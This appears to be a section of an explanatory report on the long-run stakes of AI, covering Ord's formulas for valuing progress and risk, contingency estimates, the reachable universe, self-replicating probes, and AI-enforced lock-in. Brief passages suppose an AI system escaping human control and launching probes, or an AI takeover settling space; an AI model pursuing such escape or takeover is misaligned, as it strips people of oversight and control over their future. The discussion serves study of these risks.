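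The −1 result assumes that faster progress changes when humanity faces its dangers but not how large they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that once any dangerous technology exists, standing still is dangerous too. Faster development can then lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner or by making society rich enough to spend more on safety. Ord allows for a similar effect, in which an advancement avoids the risk attached to the years it skips. In the example, an advancement that avoided even a 1-in-5-million chance of extinction would gain 2 units, turning the loss of 1 into a net gain of 1. An equally small increase in risk would remove 2 of the 9 units gained under the optimistic formula, so neither formula is much use without an estimate of how speed affects risk.

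### Changes that grow with the length of the future

Ord defines three more kinds of change. A speed-up makes everything happen faster by a constant factor, γt. With a 1% speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, δv, at every future moment. Saving a species from extinction would be a gain if its existence is good in itself. An enhancement multiplies the height of the curve by a factor, γv. Better values might do this if they guided civilisation permanently.

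Ord includes existential risk in the same scheme by treating a near-term catastrophe as a chance that the curve drops to zero immediately, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1% of V. The table applies all these formulas to the example, and then to a future twice as long.

| Change | Formula | Value if τ is 1 million years | Value if τ is 2 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
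| All progress a year sooner, end date fixed | (vτ − v0) δt | 9 | 9 |
| All progress a year sooner, end moves too | −v0 δt | −1 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, end date fixed | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γt) τ | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% speed-up, end moves too | −v̄ (1 − 1/γt) τ | −99,000 | −198,000 |
| Permanent gain of 0.1 a year | δv × τ | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Permanent enhancement of 1% | (γv − 1) v̄ τ | 100,000 | 200,000 |
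| One percentage point less chance of immediate extinction | 0.01 v̄ τ | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Getting AI's benefits a year sooner is worth 9 units whether humanity lasts one million years or two million. The permanent gain and the extra percentage point in the probability of survival are each worth about 11,000 times as much if humanity lasts one million years, and twice that if it lasts two million.

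The tie between them is a little misleading, because a permanent gain has value only if humanity survives. If the chance of immediate extinction is 20%, the gain is worth only 80,000 units on average, while a percentage point of survival is still worth 100,000. Ord therefore writes an improvement in survival as a ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%.

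In the table, the value of a speed-up with a fixed end date stays at 4.5 when τ doubles, even though its formula contains τ. Once humanity reaches the plateau there is nothing left to speed up, so the change only shortens the climb from 100 years to 99. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill makes this objection to all speed-ups. He argues that growth will probably level off or run into a physical limit, in which case a supposed speed-up was really an advancement. Ord is more open to speed-ups but sees a related problem. Farming sped up human progress enormously, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did it first probably only brought it forward.

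The low value of an advancement depends partly on the assumption that value reaches a plateau. If value instead grew exponentially right up to a fixed end, a year's advancement would make every future year better by the same percentage, and would be as good as an enhancement. Ord doubts that value could grow like that for so long. He suggests that a civilisation spreading through space might grow with the cube of time, as the volume it occupies does. A year's advancement would then add about four millionths of the future's value, compared with roughly one millionth in the example. Both are far less than the value of raising the chance of survival by one percentage point.

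The same arithmetic applies to delays, which are advancements with a negative δt. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed holding back superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the example, halting all progress for ten years would lose 90 units if the end date is fixed. Slowing one technology should lose far less, since progress in medicine and everything else could continue. Even a delay that lost the full 90 units would make up for that loss if it cut the chance of extinction by 9 in a million. People who accept Ord's assumptions should therefore care far more about whether a pause makes AI safer than about how many years it takes.

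Ord thinks even a one-year shift in all progress would be hard to achieve, but MacAskill replies that a collapse to pre-industrial technology could set civilisation back by thousands of years. In the example, a delay of five thousand years at today's level would reduce the future's value by 45,000 units, nearly as much as half a percentage point of extinction risk.

### Whose value, and how much of it?

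"Humanity" is a vague central term for a calculation about AI. MacAskill asks whether it includes uploaded human minds, AI systems that share human values, or misaligned AI systems whose existence still contains something good or bad. If v(t) drops to zero whenever people lose control, the method assigns the same value to a takeover by an AI that fills the universe with suffering as to a takeover by one that fills it with something worthless, even though people might be able to influence which of these happens.

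In the discussion under *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, Ord explained that he meant the curve to record value at the time somebody enjoys it, so a decision today that leads to a utopia in a century doesn't raise the curve today. Ord also considered counting humanity's effects on all other beings, but then the curve might not fall to zero at extinction, and the mathematics would get harder. Those are fair reasons to leave these effects out of a first model, though the omission is awkward if the next inhabitants of the Earth may be machines.

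Other people would narrow the count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks at the choice purely from the standpoint of people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence produced medicine that kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises their life expectancy if

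(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom lets people wait for safer AI, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. On Ord's way of counting, waiting a year costs 9 units at most, so in the example it is worth waiting for as long as each further year cuts the risk by about one in a million. Bostrom presents the narrower count as one perspective among several and leaves the impersonal one for later work. The gap between the two answers comes almost entirely from whether people who don't yet exist count.

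There is also a danger of looking only at whether humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates two ways in which an action can change the expected value of the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. With x for the action and b for a baseline of wasting the resources, the action is worth

(Px − Pb) Kb + Px (Kx − Kb)

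The first term is the value of the change in risk, and the second is the value of the change in how good the future would be if humanity survives. For example, a strong world government might cut the risk of extinction from engineered viruses from 1% to zero, but be authoritarian enough to make every future year 5% worse. With the numbers used above, the lower risk adds 100,000 units of value and the worse future loses 500,000. The government would therefore cause a net loss of 400,000 units, although someone who considered only existential risk would favor it.

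### Significance, persistence and contingency

Drawing the whole future twice is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to assess one law or one regime. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, start from a single feature of the world and ask how much of its value is due to a particular event. Let T be how long the feature lasts if the event happens, and V the total value that it contributes in that time. ΔT and ΔV are the differences that the event makes to these, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

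- significance is the value per year over the time that the event adds, Sig = ΔV/ΔT;
- persistence is how long the feature lasts, Per = T;
- contingency is the share of that time which would not have occurred without the event, Con = ΔT/T.

When you multiply the three, T and ΔT cancel and leave ΔV, which is the answer you wanted.

Suppose a dictatorship uses AI to entrench itself, lasts 10,000 years and reduces the world's value by 2 units a year. Suppose also that a similar dictatorship would have held power for 9,000 of those years even without AI. AI has then added only 1,000 of the 10,000 years, so contingency is 0.1, and the loss due to AI is 2 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 units, rather than the full 20,000.

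Ord's question about end dates also applies here. The 1,000 years are additional only if the dictatorship with AI falls no earlier than the one without AI would have. If AI made the regime both rise and fall 1,000 years sooner, it would last just as long, so the contingency and the loss would both be zero.

Many famous events may have low contingency. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who certainly made an invention arrive sooner but may not have caused any lasting change. Contingency depends on which event you assess. Whether anyone ever builds a misaligned superintelligence could make a permanent difference, but one company's decision to drop out of the race might change only which company builds it.

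Ord thinks contingency is a serious problem for most proposed gains and enhancements, because somebody will probably make such good improvements eventually. It is much less of a problem for existential catastrophes, which are irreversible by definition. MacAskill agrees that improvements deserve more initial scepticism, but he thinks some might never happen by default because whoever is in charge later may not want them. For example, rulers who care about satisfying preferences may never come to care about happiness, even if happiness is what matters. Ord also says that improving values before they become locked in could have a truly lasting effect. Both therefore leave room for AI to have a highly contingent effect without killing anyone.

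The definition of significance is less natural than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with a feature that would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. Without the event, the feature would be present only in the middle two periods. With the event, it is present in all four, so persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and the event adds 1 + 8 = 9 units. Significance is the 9 units divided by persistence times contingency (4 × 1/2 = 2), or 4.5 units per period. The feature's ordinary average is only 3 without the event and 3.75 with it, and using either figure as the significance would give the wrong total.

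This version also fails when an event makes something worse without making it last longer. If the dictatorship would last 10,000 years in any case, and AI surveillance raises the harm it does from 1.5 units a year to 2, then ΔT is zero. Contingency is therefore zero and significance requires dividing by zero, even though AI has done 5,000 units of damage. MacAskill and colleagues offer an alternative that handles this case. It defines significance as V/T, the average over the feature's whole life, and contingency as ΔV/V, the share of the feature's value that is due to the event. Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency then gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.25 = 5,000. This kind of contingency is harder to estimate, however, because it mixes changes in how long something lasts with changes in how much it matters.

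### Guesses, averages and effects that fade

Nobody can measure most of the inputs to these calculations. Estimates of the length of the future could be off by a factor of a thousand or more, and the final level of value depends on moral questions as well as on technology. Some comparisons avoid part of this difficulty. For instance, whether an enhancement beats a gain doesn't depend on τ, because τ appears in both formulas and cancels. Ord finds that many comparisons reduce to comparing percentages in this way. An advancement with a fixed end date beats a gain if it is a larger fraction of humanity's lifespan than the gain is of the gap between today's value and the final value. In the example, the one-year advancement is a millionth of the lifespan and the gain of 0.1 units is about a ninetieth of the gap, so the gain is worth far more.

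Contingency can't be estimated with such a shortcut. The 9,000 years in the dictatorship example are a guess about a history that will never take place. A figure of 9,900 would cut AI's share of the damage from 2,000 units to 200, and a figure of 5,000 would raise it to 10,000.

MacAskill and colleagues warn against handling this uncertainty by multiplying the best estimates of each factor when the factors are related, because the average of a product is then usually not the product of the averages. Suppose the dictatorship is equally likely to be one of two kinds, each of which does 2 units of damage a year. A fragile one lasts 100 years and has a contingency of 0.9, since hardly anyone else would have set it up. A durable one lasts 10,000 years and has a contingency of 0.1, since the conditions that keep it going would have produced something like it anyway. The fragile regime does 180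 units of damage attributable to AI and the durable one 2,000, for an average of 1,090. Multiplying the averages gives 2 × 5,050 × 0.5 = 5,050, which is almost five times too high. If the two contingencies were swapped, the same method would give an answer that was much too low.

Two methods are correct. The first works out the loss in each scenario and averages the losses, as above. The second defines contingency as the change in expected duration divided by expected duration, which here is 545/5,050, or about 0.11. Multiplying by this ratio also gives 1,090.

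Estimates of the value of survival can go wrong in a similar way. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would otherwise achieve 19% of the value of the best feasible future. A badly run world has a 38% risk and would otherwise achieve 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and the future achieves 10% of its potential. But a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, so preventing it saves a future that is expected to achieve only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could run the other way. For example, if AI turns out to need very little computing power, a takeover might be more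 likely and a good future more valuable.

Ord's refusal to discount the future matters more than any of these details. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the example's permanent gain is worth 10 units, a percentage point of survival about 7, and a year's advancement about 6. The advancement is worth the same whether or not the end date moves, because a year lost that far in the future counts for almost nothing. Almost all of the 11,000-fold gap in the table comes from giving the distant future full weight. If that weight is a mistake, the usual economic case for faster progress still holds. Forethought calls this a troubling defence of progress because it ignores the people who would lose out at the end.

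Critics have also complained that Ord's formulas assume lasting effects without evidence for them. Where researchers can measure what a programme achieves, as in global health, the difference it makes may shrink to nothing within decades or centuries. If the table's permanent gain of 0.1 a year instead halved every 50 years, its total value would be about 7 units rather than 100,000. Ord's formulas can include fading effects by multiplying a change by a curve that declines over time, but somebody still has to supply that curve. Ord has replied that most actions don't have permanent effects and that he would welcome more research on which ones do. He also notes that his case against relying on advancements doesn't depend on their being permanent, since even a permanent advancement usually does less good than a small cut in existential risk. The complaint has less force for extinction, since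 an extinct species doesn't come back.

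## How far and for how long could AI's effects extend?

A change to the long-run future matters more the farther it spreads and the longer it lasts, so estimating its value requires knowing the limits on both. Physics sets a fairly precise limit on distance. Nothing travels faster than light, and distant galaxies are moving away from us at an increasing rate, so a spacecraft launched toward a galaxy far enough away would never reach it.

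### The affectable universe

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) defines the "affectable universe" as everything that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. It is a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The observable universe is larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and less than 5% of its galaxies are affectable.

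These distances are measured on a map of the universe as it is today, ignoring later expansion. On that map, a ray of light leaving now covers about one light year in its first year. It covers less each year after that, because each light year on the map has expanded into more than a light year of real space. Lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years, and from then on the light will travel half as far on the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. The total distance is therefore finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

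Slower travel shrinks the sphere. A craft travelling at a constant fraction of light speed covers that fraction of the distance light would, and volume grows with the cube of distance. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter it could reach at light speed.

About three galaxies move out of reach every year, or one in 5 billion of the reachable total. Waiting a million years to set out would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable. Ord concludes that a delay of millions of years would be worth it for any noticeable improvement in the chance of success or in the quality of what people did when they arrived. On these figures, a ten-year pause in AI development would put one part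 in 500 million of the reachable universe out of reach.

### Sending machines to other galaxies

The journeys would take millions or billions of years, which almost rules out human passengers. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out how a civilisation could send machines instead. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when they have had so much time and space to appear. To show how easily aliens could have reached us, they designed a project that humans could carry out using known physics.

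Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels and a fully automated mine. The mine launches material into orbit around the sun, where factories turn it into more solar collectors, which beam power back to the mine. They assume that each batch of collectors takes five years to make and position. Because each batch gives the mine more power, mining speeds up, and the whole planet is dismantled in a little over 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors then capture much of the sun's light and power a set of electromagnetic launchers.

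Each launcher fires probes at other galaxies. Most of a probe is a rocket for slowing down at its destination. Its cargo is a replicator, a machine that can turn an asteroid or planet into copies of itself and anything else it has blueprints for. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator would weigh 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. They point out that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree, which then makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the weight of a replicator in a cautious 1980 design for a self-copying starship. On arrival, a replicator would build solar collectors and send probes to nearly every star in its new galaxy.

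| Launch speed and braking fuel | Distance reached (light years) | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed, fission | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed, fusion | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed, antimatter | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

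The launch times are how long the collectors would have to run to power every launch, including spares for probes that would hit dust on the way. The six hours in the title come from the fusion row. Even the slowest option with the heaviest cargo would take about as long as the time since the last ice age ended.

At half the speed of light, Ord's rule gives a reach of about 8 billion light years, twice the figure in the table. The table's figure is lower because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast. Expansion gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, whereas Ord's rule assumes that the craft makes stops along the way to get back up to speed.

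Nearly every step requires AI, from running the mine to deciding what to build in a galaxy too far away for instructions from home to arrive in time. Armstrong and Sandberg expected people to have AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. If advanced AI took over research and industry, the project could start much sooner. An AI system that had escaped human control could also attempt it.

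### Doubts about the journey

Armstrong and Sandberg identify intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as two weak points in their calculation. Both enter it through exponentials, so small errors in either greatly change the result.

A rocket that slows down by speed v has to start with a mass m₀ that is much larger than the mass m₁ it ends with:

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Here c is the speed of light and u is the effective speed of the exhaust. For their fission rocket, u is about 4% of c. Stopping from half the speed of light then takes a probe about a million times as massive as its cargo, so a 30-gram cargo needs a 31-ton probe. If the exhaust were half as fast, that ratio would be squared, and the same cargo would need a probe of about 31 million tons. Stopping from 99% of light speed with fission would take more mass than Jupiter.

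The dust calculation is similar. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of a few trillionths of a kilogram releases as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 31 probes would be needed for one to reach the most distant target. Their formula for this number is e raised to the product of the dust density, the distance and the probe's cross-section, so with ten times as much dust it becomes 31 to the power of ten, or hundreds of trillions of probes for each galaxy. They accept that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, although slower probes could survive collisions with larger grains.

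No one has built anything close to these machines. Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, roughly a thirty-fifth of the speed it would need to escape the Milky Way. A replicator would also have to start working perfectly after coasting for longer than mammals have existed, and perhaps longer than complex life has existed.

No alien probes seem to have reached us, which is another reason to doubt that the journey is possible. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Perhaps a technical barrier stopped them, though Armstrong and Sandberg point out that it would have to stop every design by every species. Or perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case our descendants would have more room. Since either explanation would fit, the absence of probes is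 only weak evidence that the journey is impossible.

If intergalactic travel proved impossible, AI's possible reach would still be very large. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and studies that Armstrong and Sandberg cite found that even fairly slow ships could settle its disc in 50 million to a billion years.

### How many lives could that be?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what people would lose by not settling space. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters that includes our own, which he assumed has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people would be alive at once. He chose this as his cautious estimate because it requires no new kind of mind.

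Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that people could live as software. According to one published design, a computer powered by a whole star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom took 10¹⁷ operations a second as a generous allowance for simulating a human brain, so one star could run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. He calculated that each second of delay in settlement loses about 10²⁹ potential lives, or more than 10 trillion on the cautious estimate.

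We can compare these with a future confined to Earth by counting everyone who could live in the roughly one billion years that the planet should stay habitable. The table assumes that each life lasts a century.

| Who lives, and where | Possible lives in a billion years |
|---|---|
| A billion people at a time, on Earth only | 10¹⁶ |
| Ten billion people around every star in the supercluster | 10³⁰ |
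| Digital minds powered by the same stars | 10⁴⁵ |

The second row adds the assumption that space travel works. The third adds the assumptions that a computer simulation of a brain would have experiences, which philosophers dispute, and that nearly all of a star's energy would go to running such simulations. Every row assumes that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption because most people think their own lives are worthwhile, but it may be less safe if the minds are software that someone else owns.

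Estimates of the number of digital lives could be much higher still. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information is proportional to its temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Ord notes that a civilisation that saved its energy for about 1.4 trillion years could in principle do around 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. He treats this as an upper bound, because hardware might not work at such low temperatures. Some physicists have questioned whether waiting would help at all. Since a single engineering question can change the estimate by a factor of 10³⁰, these figures are best read as showing that space could hold far more lives than Earth, not how many more.

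Like Ord, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact figures. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

### Why growth has to stop

An economy that grew for as long as Bostrom's civilisations might last would reach physical limits very early. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for AI safety, calculated what would happen if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, slower than in recent decades. It would double about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

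Ord's figures for energy give an even earlier limit. People use about 12 trillion watts, and all the stars in the affectable universe give off roughly 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach that total in about 3,900 years, when the fastest possible spacecraft could have travelled only 3,900 light years. At 30% a year, a rate some economists consider possible once AI can replace human labour, it would reach the total in about 290 years.

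Economic value doesn't have to track energy or atoms exactly, since people already pay more for a good film than for a bad one on the same disc. But for growth to continue forever, the value people get from each atom would have to keep doubling, and Karnofsky doubts that anything could be worth that much. He concludes that today's growth belongs to a short and unusual period, after which the economy will level off or collapse, perhaps with an explosive burst first. This supports the plateau that people often assume when they calculate the future's value as an area under a curve. It also means that most of any very long future would come after growth had stopped, when society might have little reason to change.

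### How AI could make a goal last

Human institutions have always changed. Rulers die and their heirs want different things, officials disobey, and neighbours invade. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) restates their argument using the example of a dominant world power that wants to keep one constitution in force forever.

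The power would first train an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. A written constitution depends on later judges, who interpret it in light of their own times. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so anyone can copy it exactly, including whatever it has learned about how its makers meant the constitution to apply.

Files decay, but computers can repair them by keeping several copies and correcting any bit that differs from the majority. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a given year, and a computer compares eleven copies every year. For an error to survive, at least six copies of the same bit would have to flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about 5 in 10³⁴. For a file of 10 trillion bits kept for 10 billion years, the chance of even one uncorrected error is about one in 20 billion. This assumes that errors in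 different copies are independent. Keeping the copies in different places helps protect against fires and earthquakes, but not against a flaw in the program that compares them.

The constitution would also need enforcement. Human soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, and a coup succeeds when enough of them do. If AI systems and robots did this work, the power could train all of them to obey the constitution and to stop anybody from building ones that didn't. These enforcers would never retire, but learning on the job might alter their goals, so the power would keep the original AI in storage and reload it periodically to check on them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the justices disagreed about what the American constitution meant.

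The remaining threat would be rivals, and a world government would have none on Earth. Two or more countries could get a similar result with a treaty if they could inspect each other's AI systems and confirm that those systems would enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if the large majority of economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this would be technically feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it.

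Forethought adds routes to lasting effects that don't need a constitution. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A regime that could design its citizens' preferences could make them sincerely support it, so it would have little need for secret police. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. For example, a religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt. Settling space could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first might keep them permanently.

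### Does lock-in mean that nothing changes?

Definitions of "lock-in" vary, though the term suggests a frozen society. *What is lock in* compares several. Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023) count a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. An earlier, narrower definition from Riedel requires a single AI decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order.

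Forethought prefers Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when people go from being quite unsure how it will turn out in the long run to having only a few real possibilities left. Society could still change enormously after that. MacAskill's example is a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. The winner's system of government might be unrecognisable after a thousand years, but which country won could still affect everything that came later.

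This makes lock-in easier to achieve but harder to recognise, because nobody can observe how much uncertainty about the distant future has been removed. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from sources other than extinction or AI taking control from people. His estimate is a personal judgement that the essay doesn't derive from any model.

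### From ten years to a billion

A regime could make itself permanently secure in stages. Forethought describes rulers who are safe for 10 years and use that time to make themselves safe for another 20, then another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

Whether a regime could last forever depends on how its risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. Suppose the rulers have a 5% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasted 10 years, the regime would almost certainly be gone within a thousand years. If each period were instead twice as long as the last, with the same 5% risk, a million years would take only 17 periods, and the regime would have a 42% chance of lasting that long. It would have a 25% chance of lasting a billion years, but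 it would still fall eventually. To have a good chance of lasting forever, the rulers must also keep reducing the risk per period toward zero. If the risk halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25%, their chance of never losing power is about 90%.

The transition might also happen quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could squeeze a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Governments would then face decisions about AI-run armies, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space, all within a few years. Some of the safety measures they took during that decade, such as mass surveillance, would also help anyone who wanted to stay in power afterwards.

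### What could break a lock-in

Karnofsky predicted that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls this kind of lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, but several steps in their argument are still open to doubt.

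Exact copying preserves a goal, but it doesn't settle what the goal requires in a new situation. In 1791, less than four years after the convention that wrote the constitution, Madison and Hamilton disagreed in public about whether it allowed a national bank, which undercuts MacAskill's use of them as an example. An AI from 2040 would face harder questions if someone reloaded it a million years later. Teaching it enough about the new world to answer them well might change its goals, but without that teaching it might enforce the constitution in ways its authors would have hated.

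Copies also share flaws, so a flaw that let someone corrupt one enforcer would probably let them corrupt all of them, much as one CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers. A regime could guard against this by using several different kinds of AI, but those might come to disagree with one another. The economist Robin Hanson observes on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that large software systems become harder to change as they age, until people replace them, and he suspects that a world government might decay in a similar way. With no competitor to replace it, such a government could survive for a long time in bad condition, but it would be less able to deal with a surprise.

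Surprises might keep causing disruption, though Forethought expects it to fade as civilisation approaches technological maturity and runs out of discoveries to make. Nobody knows how far off that is, or whether the last discoveries will favour whoever is already in charge. The rulers might also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could choose to give up power, though he thinks the sort of person who becomes one is unlikely to.

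Armstrong and Sandberg's design largely avoids the drift one might expect among settlements that are millions of light years apart and can't consult one another about new problems. It sends probes straight to every galaxy, so only two or three generations of machines separate the first launch from the last star, and each could carry an exact copy of the same goals. Ord calculates that neighbouring groups of galaxies would also have time to exchange messages hundreds of times before expansion cut them off. After that, a war or a bad idea in one group could never spread to another, so whatever was already in place in each group, good or bad, would be protected from outside interference.

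Aliens could interfere if any are within reach, and they also affect how much difference human extinction would make. MacAskill guesses that if people died out and most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He puts the chance that aliens will one day settle our part of the universe, if nobody from Earth does, at about 50%. If both chances are one half, our part of the universe would stay empty in a quarter of the futures in which humans die out. If the replacements were as good as we would have been, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears. An AI takeover is different because the AI would probably settle the region itself.

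### What history shows about persistence

Economists have looked for evidence that events can still affect societies centuries later. Melissa Dell (2010) studied the *mita*, a system of forced labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812 to supply its mines. Dell compared places on either side of the old *mita* boundary and found that, about two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed roughly 25% less than those just outside. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012) found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more common in German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death, nearly six hundred years earlier.

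Many studies of this kind may have seriously overstated their certainty. Places near each other tend to be alike in ways such as climate, religion and income, so data on 500 neighbouring districts contain far fewer than 500 independent observations. A standard statistical test that ignores this will show patterns where there is only chance. Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, checked 27 persistence studies from leading journals. Kelly replaced each study's historical cause with random numbers generated so that nearby places got similar values. In most cases this noise explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. When Kelly replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical cause often still appeared to explain it.

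We also can't tell from published studies what share of events have lasting effects. Economists choose to study a medieval pogrom or a colonial boundary because they suspect it left a mark, and papers that find no lasting effect are harder to publish. Even so, there is some published evidence of effects fading. Voigtländer and Voth found a weaker link, or none, in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

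MacAskill uses history mainly to show that rulers try to make their values permanent. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I tried to make England Catholic by burning Protestants, but within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. These two cases suggest that it may be easier to destroy a set of beliefs permanently than to establish one permanently, because a new belief lasts only if every later generation supports it.

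Even the best persistence studies cover only a few hundred years, less than a thousandth of a million years. Someone who thinks AI's effects will fade can point out that the effects of nearly everything else have faded. MacAskill replies that past change had particular causes, such as death and conquest, and that AI could remove them, so a long period of change could still end in a stable state. That reply is reasonable, but it means that history can't support the case for lock-in either. The case relies on an engineering argument about machines that don't exist, and the least certain part is whether anyone could train an AI to hold a complicated goal reliably.

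### What "unbounded in reach" can still mean

The limit on distance depends on dark energy, the unexplained energy that is speeding up the universe's expansion. In the standard model of cosmology, its density is constant. In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening, though the evidence was not strong enough to count as a discovery. A modest weakening would still leave a finite number of reachable galaxies. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no such limit, and a civilisation could keep going forever. Ord suspects that its resources would be finite even then, because most matter may have decayed before anyone reached it and because other civilisations would eventually block its path. But he can't rule out an infinite amount of computing in such a universe. If dark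 energy instead grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving much less time for anything.

On the standard model, then, no failure of AI could affect more than about 20 billion galaxies, so the loss would be finite.

An AI failure could be unbounded in reach if nothing were sure to stop it from spreading. Even a full-scale nuclear war would leave the other planets as they are. An AI system that had defeated all opposition on Earth and could build its own industry might go much farther, because Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes only a few decades to get from the first mine to launching probes to every reachable galaxy. If people regained control of Earth after the launch, they couldn't call the probes back. They could send others at the same top speed, but those would arrive after the first replicators had started building.

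Before the launch, the system's reach would be much more limited. It would still depend on mines, factories and power stations that people could attack. If it never left Earth, it could control only one planet, for about a billion years.

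## Why might the long-run stakes be much smaller than they look?

Humanity could physically last for billions of years, but only by surviving every century along the way. People who estimate astronomical stakes usually assume a long future and then calculate how much of it a disaster would destroy. If something else would probably have ended that future soon afterwards, preventing the disaster saves much less.

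Other objections accept that the future could be vast but question how that should affect what people do. One is that even if an AI disaster would mean the loss of trillions of lives, people today may not be able to predictably make one less likely. Another is that no number of future lives justifies neglecting people whom AI is harming now.

### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Many people who think it is overwhelmingly important to prevent existential catastrophe also think that one is quite likely. These beliefs seem to support each other, but Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that they conflict. He starts from a simple model of Ord's in which each century of human life is worth v, each carries the same probability r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the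 future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

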